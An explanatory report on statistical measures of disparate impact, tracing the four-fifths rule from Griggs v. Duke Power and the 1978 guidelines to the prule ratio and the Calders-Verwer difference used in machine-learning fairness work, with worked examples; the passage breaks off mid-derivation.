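# Disparate impact measures: the prule ratio, the Calders-Verwer difference and how they relate

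## Selection rates, parity and the idea of disparate impact

Disparate impact measures are statistics that compare how often two groups of people receive a favourable decision, such as a job offer, a loan or a university place. Two are widely used. The prule ratio divides the lower success rate by the higher one. It generalises the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for checking employers' hiring. The Calders-Verwer difference, or CV difference, subtracts the lower rate from the higher. It comes from machine learning and is named after the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer. Both measures are calculated from the same table of counts, but they can give quite different impressions of the same gap.

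### The two-by-two table

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and the company selects 360 of them.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 360 | 600 | a = 40% |
| Group B | 120 | 280 | 400 | b = 30% |
| Both groups | 360 | 640 | 1,000 | q = 36% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. It is 240/600 = 40% for group A and 120/400 = 30% for group B. The letter a stands for the higher rate and b for the lower, whichever group has it. Here prule is b/a = 30/40 = 0.75, and the CV difference is a − b = 10 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same when a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a few classes, makes the decision. The "selected" column then counts the people for whom the program predicts the favourable class, and machine-learning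 papers call the rate a positive prediction rate.

The overall selection rate, q, is 360/1,000, or 36%. It is the average of the two groups' selection rates, weighted by their population shares of 60% and 40%. If w is the population share of the group with the higher rate, then q = wa + (1 − w)b, which here gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 30% = 36%. So q always lies between b and a, closer to the rate of the larger group.

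Selection rates are calculated along the rows, and it is easy to read down a column by mistake. Group B makes up 40% of the applicants but only a third of the people selected (120 of 360). That shortfall has the same source as the gap between the two groups' selection rates, 30% and 40%. However, a third is group B's share of the people selected, not its selection rate, and neither measure uses it.

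### Statistical parity

Statistical parity, also commonly called demographic parity, means equal selection rates, a = b. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use the second name and require each outcome to be equally likely for members of either group. If the company kept its 360 places and selected at parity, both groups would have a rate of 36%. It would then select 216 people from group A and 144 from group B, so 24 places would move from one group to the other.

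Both measures identify parity: the ratio b/a equals 1, and the difference a − b equals 0, exactly when a = b. The one exception is a process that selects nobody, where the difference is 0 but the ratio, 0/0, is undefined. Otherwise, an auditor using either measure would reach the same conclusion about whether a process has reached parity, but could reach different conclusions about how far it falls short. For example, selection rates of 2% and 1% give a prule of 0.5, which suggests a large disparity, and a CV difference of one percentage point, which suggests a small one.

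Selection rates in real data are almost never exactly equal, so people mostly measure how far they depart from parity. Yeom and Tschantz accordingly treat the four-fifths rule as a relaxed form of parity that accepts a ratio somewhat below one.

### What a selection rate leaves out

The table doesn't show which applicants deserved to be selected. Suppose exactly 240 people in group A and 120 in group B could do the job well. One employer selects exactly those 360 people. Another selects 240 applicants from group A and 120 from group B at random. Both employers produce the table above, with a prule of 0.75 and a CV difference of 10 points, even though the first made no mistakes and the second probably made hundreds.

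A measure that compares error rates between groups would tell the two employers apart. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) proposes one. The first employer passes because it makes no errors in either group, while the one using the hats turns away about 60% of the capable people in group A and 70% of those in group B.

Selection rates have the practical advantage that they can be calculated from the decisions alone. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it often cannot calculate its error rates. That may be part of the reason measures based on selection rates are so common. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers, of which 136 used the difference in positive prediction rates and 60 used the ratio.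 Equality of opportunity, the most popular measure that also needs the true outcomes, appeared in 91. It compares how often each group's deserving members receive the favourable prediction.

Whether a measure should ignore correctness depends on how far one trusts the records. Yeom and Tschantz argue against ignoring it with the example of a model that predicts physical strength. If the model must give men and women favourable predictions at equal rates, it may be too inaccurate to be useful. But the records used to judge correctness can reflect past discrimination. A court that wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime has data only on who was arrested again. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a classifier can match those data perfectly and still be unfair.

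Yeom and Tschantz call the trait that matters the construct (reoffending, for example, as opposed to rearrest). They object to a model when the gap between groups in its outputs is larger than the gap in the construct. People usually cannot measure the construct, so they have to assume something about it. If they assume that the groups do not differ in the construct, no gap in outputs is permitted, and statistical parity is the right test. If they assume that the recorded data reflect the construct accurately, some gap in selection rates may be legitimate, and Yeom and Tschantz recommend requiring equal error rates. Two people with the same idea of discrimination can therefore choose different measures because they make different assumptions about the construct.

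### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers distinguish two ways of violating it. Disparate treatment is intentional or direct discrimination, in which an employer treats people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face and applies to everyone falls more heavily on a protected group, meaning one defined by a trait listed in the statute.

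*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case behind the idea of disparate impact, involved both disparate treatment and disparate impact at one workplace. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Duke Power Company's Dan River station in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company openly practiced disparate treatment by employing Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments.

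On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in jobs outside Labor to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to the high school diploma it had required of new hires for those jobs since 1955. It soon allowed existing employees without a diploma to transfer out of Labor if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. The rules did not mention race, and the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind them, so the Court of Appeals decided the matter in the company's favour.

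The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". A requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable relation to the job is unlawful even if the employer meant well. Duke Power could not show that either of its requirements was related to the job. It had adopted both without meaningful study because it judged that they would improve the workforce, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the work satisfactorily without a diploma.

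The figures showing the disparity are in a footnote. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case involving a battery of tests that included the two Duke Power used, 58% of white test-takers passed, compared with 6% of Black test-takers. The Court calculated neither a ratio nor a difference, but *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) divides 6 by 58 to get a ratio of 10.3%. The corresponding CV difference is 52 points. For the diplomas, the ratio is about 35% and the difference is 22 points.

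None of these rates describes job applicants at Dan River. One pair covers the men of a whole state, and the other comes from a different dispute. This hardly mattered with gaps so wide, but when gaps are narrower, the choice of comparison population can decide a case. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers one might compare with the population of the borough or of all New York City. They note that some claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

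*Griggs* did not require statistical parity. The Court said that Congress had not ordered employers to prefer less qualified people because of their origins, and that tests remain lawful if they reasonably measure job performance. An unequal selection rate can therefore be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for the practice behind it, but any difference in selection rates violates statistical parity, whatever the reason.

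Machine learning researchers have also narrowed the meaning of disparate treatment. In law, it depends on why the employer acted. *Fairness Constraints* (2015), an earlier paper from Zafar's group, requires only that the classifier make decisions without using the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. A classifier can meet that condition and still select one group far less often, because other inputs are correlated with the attribute, as diplomas were with race in North Carolina.

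### The three steps of a case

In 1991, Congress added a three-step structure for disparate impact claims to Title VII. The claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. An imbalanced workforce is not enough by itself, but the claimant need not single out one practice if the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative practice, known as a less discriminatory alternative, that the employer refuses to adopt.

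Duke Power, had it faced this scheme, would have fallen at the second step.

Selection rates matter most at the first step. They can matter again at the third, which involves comparing the disparity under two practices, but they cannot show whether a test is related to a job. The provision sets no ratio, gap or threshold. There is also disagreement about how to read the steps. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that would require more from claimants and less from employers. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

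### One phrase, several meanings

The term "disparate impact" does not appear in the *Griggs* opinion. It came into use afterwards, as Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* notes, and has since taken on several meanings. Watkins and Chen list four: a body of discrimination law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has violated that law, the legal reasoning that leads to such a finding, and a number.

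Even the statute uses "disparate impact" in two senses. In "causes a disparate impact", the term refers to the disparity, which is only the first step of a claim, but in an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact", it refers to the whole claim. Writers can therefore correctly say that disparate impact is not in itself illegal when they mean the disparity alone, before the employer has given its reasons.

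In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman and colleagues generalised the four-fifths rule into a definition that an algorithm could test. They said that a data set "has disparate impact" when the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 or lower. They also noted that the Supreme Court had resisted any rigid formula and that business necessity could excuse a disparity, but it is easier to reuse a definition than the caveats around it. The definition equates a low ratio with disparate impact, whereas agencies following the 1978 guidelines generally regard a low ratio as evidence.

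Software then spread the name "disparate impact". In 2022, Watkins and Chen examined seven fairness toolkits and found that IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Salesforce's Einstein used this name for the ratio, while other toolkits used different names. The documentation of one package, Audit-AI, wrongly described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency responsible for Title VII). Microsoft's Fairlearn used the plainer "selection rate ratio" and suggested no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who borrowed the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit because Fairlearn had none.

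They ask researchers to stop calling the number disparate impact, but the usage persists. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still writes "disparate impact ratio" for the quotient of two selection rates. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) shows how the double meaning can muddle an argument. It objects that disparate impact "lacks situational context" and so misses a nuance of the law, which is true of the ratio but not of the legal doctrine, whose second step examines that context.

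Watkins and Chen are right about the name, and plainer names are available. From here on, this report uses "disparate impact" only in its legal sense, to mean a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. "Adverse impact", the term in the 1978 guidelines, means the same. The report calls the numerical measures prule and the CV difference.

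## The four-fifths rule and the prule ratio

In *Griggs*, the Court did not specify how large a disparity had to be before employers had to justify a test, and lower courts decided case by case. In 1972 one federal appeals court treated a disparity of 1.5 to 1 as large enough, while in 1975 another considered a gap between 33% and 29% too small to need further scrutiny. Justifying a test normally meant validating it, or showing through a formal study that test results correlate with job performance. Industrial psychologists estimated in the mid-1970s that only 200 to 300 of them were qualified and available to do this work, so employers needed some way to decide which tests to study first.

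### Where the 80% came from

In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, the state agency that handled job discrimination, appointed a 32-member Technical Advisory Committee on Testing. The commission's guidelines, published in October 1972, were the first official document to apply an 80% figure to adverse impact, but they used it differently from how it is used now. To establish an "adverse effect", the gap between the rejection rates of a protected group and of the remaining applicants had to be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. Even then, there was no adverse effect if the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80% of the others' rate. A ratio below 80% therefore did not establish an adverse effect unless the gap in rejection rates was also significant.

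The usual explanation for the 80% threshold comes from the consultant Dan Biddle. His 2005 handbook for practitioners, *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, is also a common reference for the rule in machine learning. In Biddle's account, some committee members favoured 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone derived the figure from statistics or case law.

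The Labor Department's office for federal contractors took up the 80% rule in a 1974 memorandum. By the end of 1976, federal agencies had two conflicting sets of guidelines on employee selection, and the Carter administration pushed for a single set. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the Uniform Guidelines in August 1978.

More than 200 organisations and individuals had commented on the draft. According to EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), some employers and professionals wanted statistical significance to be the basic test, while some civil rights groups thought the four-fifths rule permitted some unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected both views. They replied that most employers do not fill enough positions in any one job to rely mainly on significance tests,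 and that the agencies wanted a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies. This is a reasonable case for a rule of thumb, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 80%.

In section 4D of the guidelines, reproduced in EEOC (2024), the agencies wrote that they would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They would generally not regard a higher rate as such evidence. Unlike under California's earlier rule, a low ratio counted against the employer without a significance test, and each group was compared with the most successful group instead of with all the remaining applicants.

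### The calculation in section 4D

The agencies explained the calculation in a companion document, EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the Federal Register (1979) printed in March of the following year. It has four steps:

1. For each group, divide the number of people selected by the number who applied.
2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide each group's rate by that highest rate. The agencies call the result the impact ratio.
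4. Check whether any impact ratio is below 0.8.

One of their examples has four groups:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 | No |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | No |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | Yes |

On these figures alone, the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants. The Hispanic rate is exactly four-fifths of the white rate, which satisfies the rule.

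The company in the previous section, which selected 40% of group A and 30% of group B, also has a ratio of 0.75. If it moved six of its 360 places from group A to group B, the rates would be 39% and 31.5% and the ratio would rise to 0.81. It would have to move 24 places, four times as many, to reach parity.

The result also depends on whom the employer counts. An applicant is anyone who has indicated an interest in being considered, but people who withdraw voluntarily are not counted. The employer first checks the whole selection process for a job, from application to final decision. It usually has to check the separate tests and interviews only if the whole process has an adverse impact. It can generally skip groups that make up less than 2% of both the local labour force and the applicants, but it must still keep records on them.

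### Exceptions on both sides of the line

A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers. The agencies give the example of an employer that selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The selection rates are 15% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.67, but four selections are too few to support a conclusion.

The agencies also suggest imagining that one job had gone to somebody else. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, Black applicants would have the higher rate, 20% compared with 18.75%. The agencies generally would not act on a difference that one hire could reverse, unless the lower rate continued long enough to form a pattern. This would not excuse the company with 1,000 applicants, because moving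 one job only raises its ratio from 0.75 to 0.76.

A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. The agencies give the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, a policy that would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a very large population and the policy excludes Hispanic people at two and a half times the rate of non-Hispanic white people.

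Recruitment can also distort the ratio. An employer that recruits widely in one group may attract an unusual pool of applicants from it, and the group's selection rate may fall even though the employer's standards have not changed. An employer with a reputation for rejecting a group may discourage most of its members from applying, and if only the strongest still apply, the ratio can look acceptable. Section 4D allows the agencies to take both effects into account.

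The agencies expressly denied that the rule tolerates up to 20% discrimination. They use the ratio to draw an initial inference and to decide when to ask for more information, and other evidence can establish unlawful discrimination whatever the ratio is. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, credit the rule with intuitive appeal and simple arithmetic but find many ambiguities in its definition and use. The exceptions are one source of ambiguity, because two people can agree on every count in the table and still disagree about whether the numbers are small or the gap is practically significant.

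### How machine learning adopted the ratio

Feldman and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2015, dropped the exceptions and kept the ratio. Written out, their test finds disparate impact if

P(favourable outcome | minority group) / P(favourable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

Each P(... | ...) is a group's selection rate. A ratio of exactly 0.8 fails this test, whereas the agencies found adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8, and so found none for the Hispanic applicants in their example. The more important difference is that this test always puts the minority group's rate in the numerator. If the minority group had the higher rate, the ratio would exceed 1 and the data set would pass, however large the gap.

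*Fairness Constraints*, which cites Biddle's handbook for the rule, removed this asymmetry and let the threshold vary. Its p%-rule requires the ratio to be at least p/100, so the four-fifths rule becomes the 80%-rule, and a developer who wants smaller gaps can ask for a 90%-rule instead. Let r be the selection rate of people with some attribute, such as being female, and r′ the rate of everyone without it. Then

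prule = min(r/r′, r′/r).

For rates of 30% and 40%, the two fractions are 0.75 and 1.33, and the minimum is 0.75. Swapping the groups swaps the fractions but leaves the minimum unchanged, so the user need not decide in advance which group is disadvantaged. The guidelines already worked this way, because they compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. With two groups, prule equals the impact ratio of the group with the lower rate.

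The four-fifths rule and the prule ratio can differ when there are more than two groups, because the prule formula compares a group with everyone outside it. That comparison is closer to California's 1972 wording than to section 4D. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since when an attribute has only two values, everyone outside one group is in the other.

Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule* that the legal inquiry is retrospective, examining whether a practice has already caused a disadvantage. Developers also use the ratio prospectively, as an objective that shapes the model. Raghavan and Kim warn that this affects incentives and makes the measure easier to game. The company above could reach 0.81 by picking six people from group B at random, without finding out why its selection process favours group A.

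People also apply the 80% threshold to problems that the guidelines do not address. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, note that researchers often accept a relative difference of up to 20% in groups' false positive rates (the share of undeserving cases that receive the positive prediction). The web version of Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, recommends the same 20%. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos consider this use of the threshold unjustified. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the Fairlearn toolkit's documentation, states that the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law and that using it may give developers an unwarranted sense of legal safety.

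This objection holds for the threshold but not for the ratio itself. A bank can learn something useful from finding that it approves one group's loan applications at 70% of another group's rate. But it can't conclude from the employment guidelines that 70% is unacceptable for loans or that 80% would be fine.

### Direction, zeros and shortfalls

Software packages calculate the ratio in different ways. Fairlearn divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so its result never exceeds 1. Others always put the same group's rate in the numerator, so their result can exceed 1. Holistic AI's library divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, and its documentation, *Binary Classification*, gives an acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2.

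That range is not symmetric. Swapping the groups inverts the ratio, so the upper limit that matches 0.8 is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose the privileged group has a selection rate of 50% and the unprivileged group 61%. The ratio is 1.22, which is outside Holistic AI's range. If the user had labelled the groups the other way round, the ratio would be 50/61, or 0.82, and the same decisions would pass. The prule is 0.82 under either labelling. The range therefore requires a prule of at least 0.83 when the unprivileged group has the higher selection rate, but only 0.80 when it has the lower one. The documentation contains no reason for a stricter limit in one direction, and 1.2 was more likely chosen because it looks like the mirror image of 0.8.

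A more serious problem is that the same documentation gives a formula for a group's success rate that doesn't match its description. The description is correct: positive outcomes divided by all outcomes. But the formula divides true positives by true positives plus false positives, which is precision, the share of selected people who deserved to be selected. The employer in the previous section selected exactly the 360 applicants who could do the job, so its precision is 100% in both groups. The printed formula would therefore give a ratio of 1, although the ratio of selection rates is 0.75. Anyone comparing ratios from two packages should check the formula as well as the name.

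If a process selects nobody from one group and somebody from the other, prule is 0. One of the two fractions in the formula then requires division by zero, but dividing the lower rate by the higher avoids the problem. The ratio is 0 whether the other group's rate is 1% or 90%, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. If both rates are zero, the ratio is 0/0 and the software must follow some convention. Returning 1 is reasonable because the rates are equal, but it gives a perfect score to a classifier that rejects everyone.

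Some researchers report 1 − prule, so that 0 means parity and larger numbers mean larger disparities. This is the shortfall in the lower rate as a fraction of the higher rate. With rates of 40% and 30%, 1 − prule is 0.25. If the company had selected group B's 400 applicants at group A's rate, it would have taken 160 of them instead of 120, and the missing 40 people are 25% of 160. The rates themselves differ by 10 percentage points, not 25.

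### Three or more groups

Suppose a company receives 400 applications from each of three groups. An auditor can compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, as in section 4D, or with the rate for all applicants outside the group, as in the prule formula.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to highest rate | Rate of everyone else | prule against everyone else |
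|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 50% | 1.00 | 42% | 0.84 |
| B | 180 | 45% | 0.90 | 44.5% | 0.99 |
| C | 156 | 39% | 0.78 | 47.5% | 0.82 |

Group C falls below 0.8 when compared with the highest rate, but all three groups pass when each is compared with everyone else, even though the company's decisions are the same. The second comparison gives group C a lower benchmark because it combines group A's 50% with group B's 45%.

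Every group's rate, and every average of several groups' rates, lies between the lowest rate and the highest, so no comparison between them can give a smaller ratio than the lowest rate divided by the highest. A process that passes when each group is compared with the highest rate will therefore also pass when each is compared with the rest, but the reverse is not always true. Developers who say they apply the four-fifths rule but compare each group with the rest are using a more lenient test than the one in the guidelines.

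An auditor could also compare every pair of groups. The ratios are 0.90 for A and B, 0.87 for B and C, and 0.78 for A and C. The smallest is again the lowest rate divided by the highest, so the overall result is the same as under section 4D. The extra comparisons can be informative because they show how the groups in the middle compare with each other.

Each group can also be compared with the whole population, including its own members. The overall selection rate here is 44.7%, and group C's ratio to it is 0.87, which shows less disparity than any of the earlier comparisons. The larger a group is, the more its own rate influences the overall rate. If group C made up 90% of the applicants, its ratio to the overall rate would be close to 1 almost regardless of the other groups' selection rates.

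When groups are small, a single decision may matter more than the choice of benchmark. Fairlearn's documentation has a toy example with 18 people in three groups. The selection rates are 75%, 50% and 50%, so the ratio is 0.67. But the group with the highest rate has only four members, and changing one of their predictions from positive to negative would make all three rates 50% and raise the ratio to 1.

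### Intersections and differential fairness

The guidelines require employers to compare men with women and racial groups with each other, but not to compare combinations of the two, such as Black women with white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to adversely affect a subgroup.

Although it may be unlikely, a selection process can satisfy the four-fifths rule for both sex and race while selecting some subgroups at much lower rates. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and their selection rates are 60%, 40%, 40% and 60%. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants then all have a selection rate of 50%, so both required comparisons give a ratio of 1. Yet the rate for white women and Black men is only two-thirds of the rate for the other two subgroups. The agencies left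 some room for such cases by saying that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

Differential fairness, a definition that Foulds and colleagues published in 2020, extends the ratio to these intersections. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, express it as a limit on the ratio of selection rates for every pair of subgroups:

e^(−ε) ≤ rate of one subgroup / rate of another ≤ e^ε.

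Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and ε is the tolerance, which is zero only for perfect parity. An ε of 0.223 gives limits of 0.8 and 1.25, so applying the 80% rule to every pair of subgroups is a special case of this definition. The four subgroups above meet the definition only if ε is at least 0.405, because the highest rate is 1.5 times the lowest. The original definition sets the same limit for every possible outcome, including rejection, so it can be stricter than a limit on selection rates alone.

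When auditors check every subgroup, each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups and leaves fewer people in each. Some subgroups will have extreme rates by chance, and the result depends on the two subgroups whose rates differ most. Fairlearn's documentation warns that the more groups auditors divide people into, the more likely it is that at least one will fail the test.

### Building the measures from parts

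Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also wrote a software library, FairBench, that treats a bias measure as a combination of four choices. The user chooses which groups to compare, what to calculate for each group, how to compare two results, and how to reduce many comparisons to one number. Several measures then differ in only one or two places:

| Measure | Groups compared | Calculated for each | Comparison | Reduction |
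|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − prule | A group and everyone else | Selection rate | 1 − (one rate / other rate) | Largest |
| CV difference | A group and everyone else | Selection rate | One rate − other rate | Largest |
| Differential bias | Every pair of subgroups | Selection rate | 1 − (one rate / other rate) | Largest |
| Statistical parity subgroup fairness | Each subgroup and the whole population | Selection rate | Absolute difference | Average weighted by group size |

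The library makes each comparison in both directions and takes the largest result, so there is no need to identify the group with the higher rate first. For rates of 40% and 30%, the relative shortfall is 0.25 in one direction and −0.33 in the other, so the result is 0.25. Subtraction gives 10 points and −10 points, so the result is 10 points, which is the CV difference. The two measures share three of their four parts and differ only in the operation that compares the rates.

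The other columns matter as much as that operation. In the example with groups A, B and C, the largest relative shortfall is 22% when the auditor compares every pair and 18% when the auditor compares each group with everyone else, so the process fails the four-fifths rule under the first method and passes under the second. A weighted average can hide more, because a small subgroup with a very low selection rate contributes little to it. Reporting "the ratio" without saying which groups were on each side therefore leaves out a choice that can change the result.

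### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to publish a version of the ratio. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias each year and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. This follows section 4D, but the city also requires ratios for combinations of these categories, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

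Many hiring tools give each candidate a score and leave the selection to a recruiter, so the auditor cannot calculate a selection rate. The city's rules instead use a scoring rate, the share of a category's members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is the category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

The median may be far from the employer's cutoff. If two groups have 100 candidates each, and 52 from the first and 48 from the second score above the median, the impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 18% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.11. The published ratio would still be 0.92, which is correct under the rules but doesn't reflect this disparity.

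Few employers appear to publish anything. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or falls outside it.

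In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

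## The Calders-Verwer difference

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule to check decisions that employers had already made. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), Calders and Verwer instead asked how to train a classifier on past decisions without copying the bias in them.

### Learning from tainted labels

A classifier learns from past cases, each labelled with its outcome. For a program that screens job applicants, the labels might record whom a company's managers hired. If the managers favoured men, a program that predicts their decisions accurately will also favour men. Treating men and women alike will lower the program's accuracy, because its predictions will match the managers' decisions less often.

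Calders and Verwer therefore added a second requirement, that the classifier's decisions be independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex, so that a person's sex gives no information about their chance of a favourable decision. They tried three ways of modifying naive Bayes, a simple classifier, to meet this requirement.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* that the requirement implies some distrust of the labels. But *Fairness Constraints* assumes that biased labels still contain some information about the correct ones, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Roughly, the developer trusts the managers' choices among the men and among the women, but not their choices between men and women.

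Independence can be a sensible requirement even when nobody made a prejudiced decision. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a survey in which researchers each visit different hospitals and ask whether patients are anxious. If one researcher diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a classifier may learn to associate that researcher's region with anxiety. They also describe a bank that can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments, and is tempted to use ethnicity as a proxy. Using the proxy is illegal even if the bank's records are accurate and it improves the bank's predictions.

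### The score and its names

To measure how far a classifier is from independence, Calders and Verwer used the following score:

score = P(favourable outcome | favoured group) − P(favourable outcome | deprived group).

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the Calders-Verwer difference with ten job applicants. The employer accepts four of the five men and two of the five women, so the difference is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40%. They describe a woman as 40% less likely to be accepted "in absolute numbers", but "40 percentage points" would be clearer, because a woman's chance is 50% lower than a man's.

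Calders and Verwer called this number the discrimination score. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues renamed it the Calders-Verwer score, or CV score, in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012). They generally avoided the word "discrimination" because data miners also use it to mean classification, which may be why they named the score after its inventors.

The Calders-Verwer difference has several other names. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls it the mean difference, as does the FAccT software tutorial *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*. If 1 stands for a favourable outcome and 0 for an unfavourable one, a group's mean outcome is its selection rate. Fairness software often uses the term "statistical parity difference". Epidemiologists use "risk difference" when they compare, for example, how often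 two groups fall ill.

The 2012 paper illustrates the score with Calders and Verwer's results for the Adult data set, a collection of US census records often used to test classifiers. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, so the score in the data was 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier trained to predict high income had a score of 0.34. Without sex as an input, its score was still 0.28, because other inputs are correlated with sex. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to classifiers' tendency to learn simple patterns. Classifiers often discard rare patterns to generalise, and women with high incomes were rare in the data.

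### Signed and absolute versions

Calders and Verwer's score is positive when the favoured group has the higher selection rate and negative when the deprived group does. Other researchers subtract in the opposite order. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the unprotected group's rate from the protected group's and calls the result "Statistical Parity". If group B is the protected group, the company that selected 40% of group A and 30% of group B has a score of 0.10 under the first convention and −0.10 under the second. The CV difference is the absolute value, 0.10 in both cases.

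Like prule, the absolute version treats the two groups alike, but it does not show which group is favoured. If one branch of a company favours men by 10 points and another favours women by 10 points, the signed scores average zero and the absolute ones average 10 points. An upper limit of 0.05 on the signed score allows a gap of any size in the other direction.

Kamiran and Calders preferred a difference to a ratio because standard statistical tests for comparing two proportions use the difference, though they accepted that similar arguments could support a ratio. Brzezinski and colleagues add that differences stay between −1 and 1 and are less likely to require division by zero.

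### Converting points into people

A CV difference of 0.05 means the selection rates are five percentage points apart. If the group with the lower rate has 1,000 applicants, it would need 50 more selections to match the other group's rate. In general, the shortfall is the number of people in that group multiplied by the CV difference.

This assumes that the extra selections are new places. The company with 1,000 applicants would need to add 40 places, but it could also reach parity by moving 24 existing places from one group to the other, because each move lowers one group's selection rate and raises the other's.

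### Covariance and AUC

The number of places to move is closely related to the covariance between group membership and the decision, a standard measure of how two quantities vary together. Let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let D be 1 for people who are selected and 0 for everyone else. Let π be the population share of group B, which has the lower rate. The covariance is the average of G × D minus the average of G times the average of D. These averages are:

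- G × D: (1 − π)a, the share of all people who are both in group A and selected
- G: 1 − π
- D: q, the overall selection rate

The covariance is therefore (1 − π)a − (1 − π)q, or (1 − π)(a − q). Since q = (1 − π)a + πb, the gap a − q equals π(a − b), and so

Cov(G, D) = π(1 − π)(a − b).

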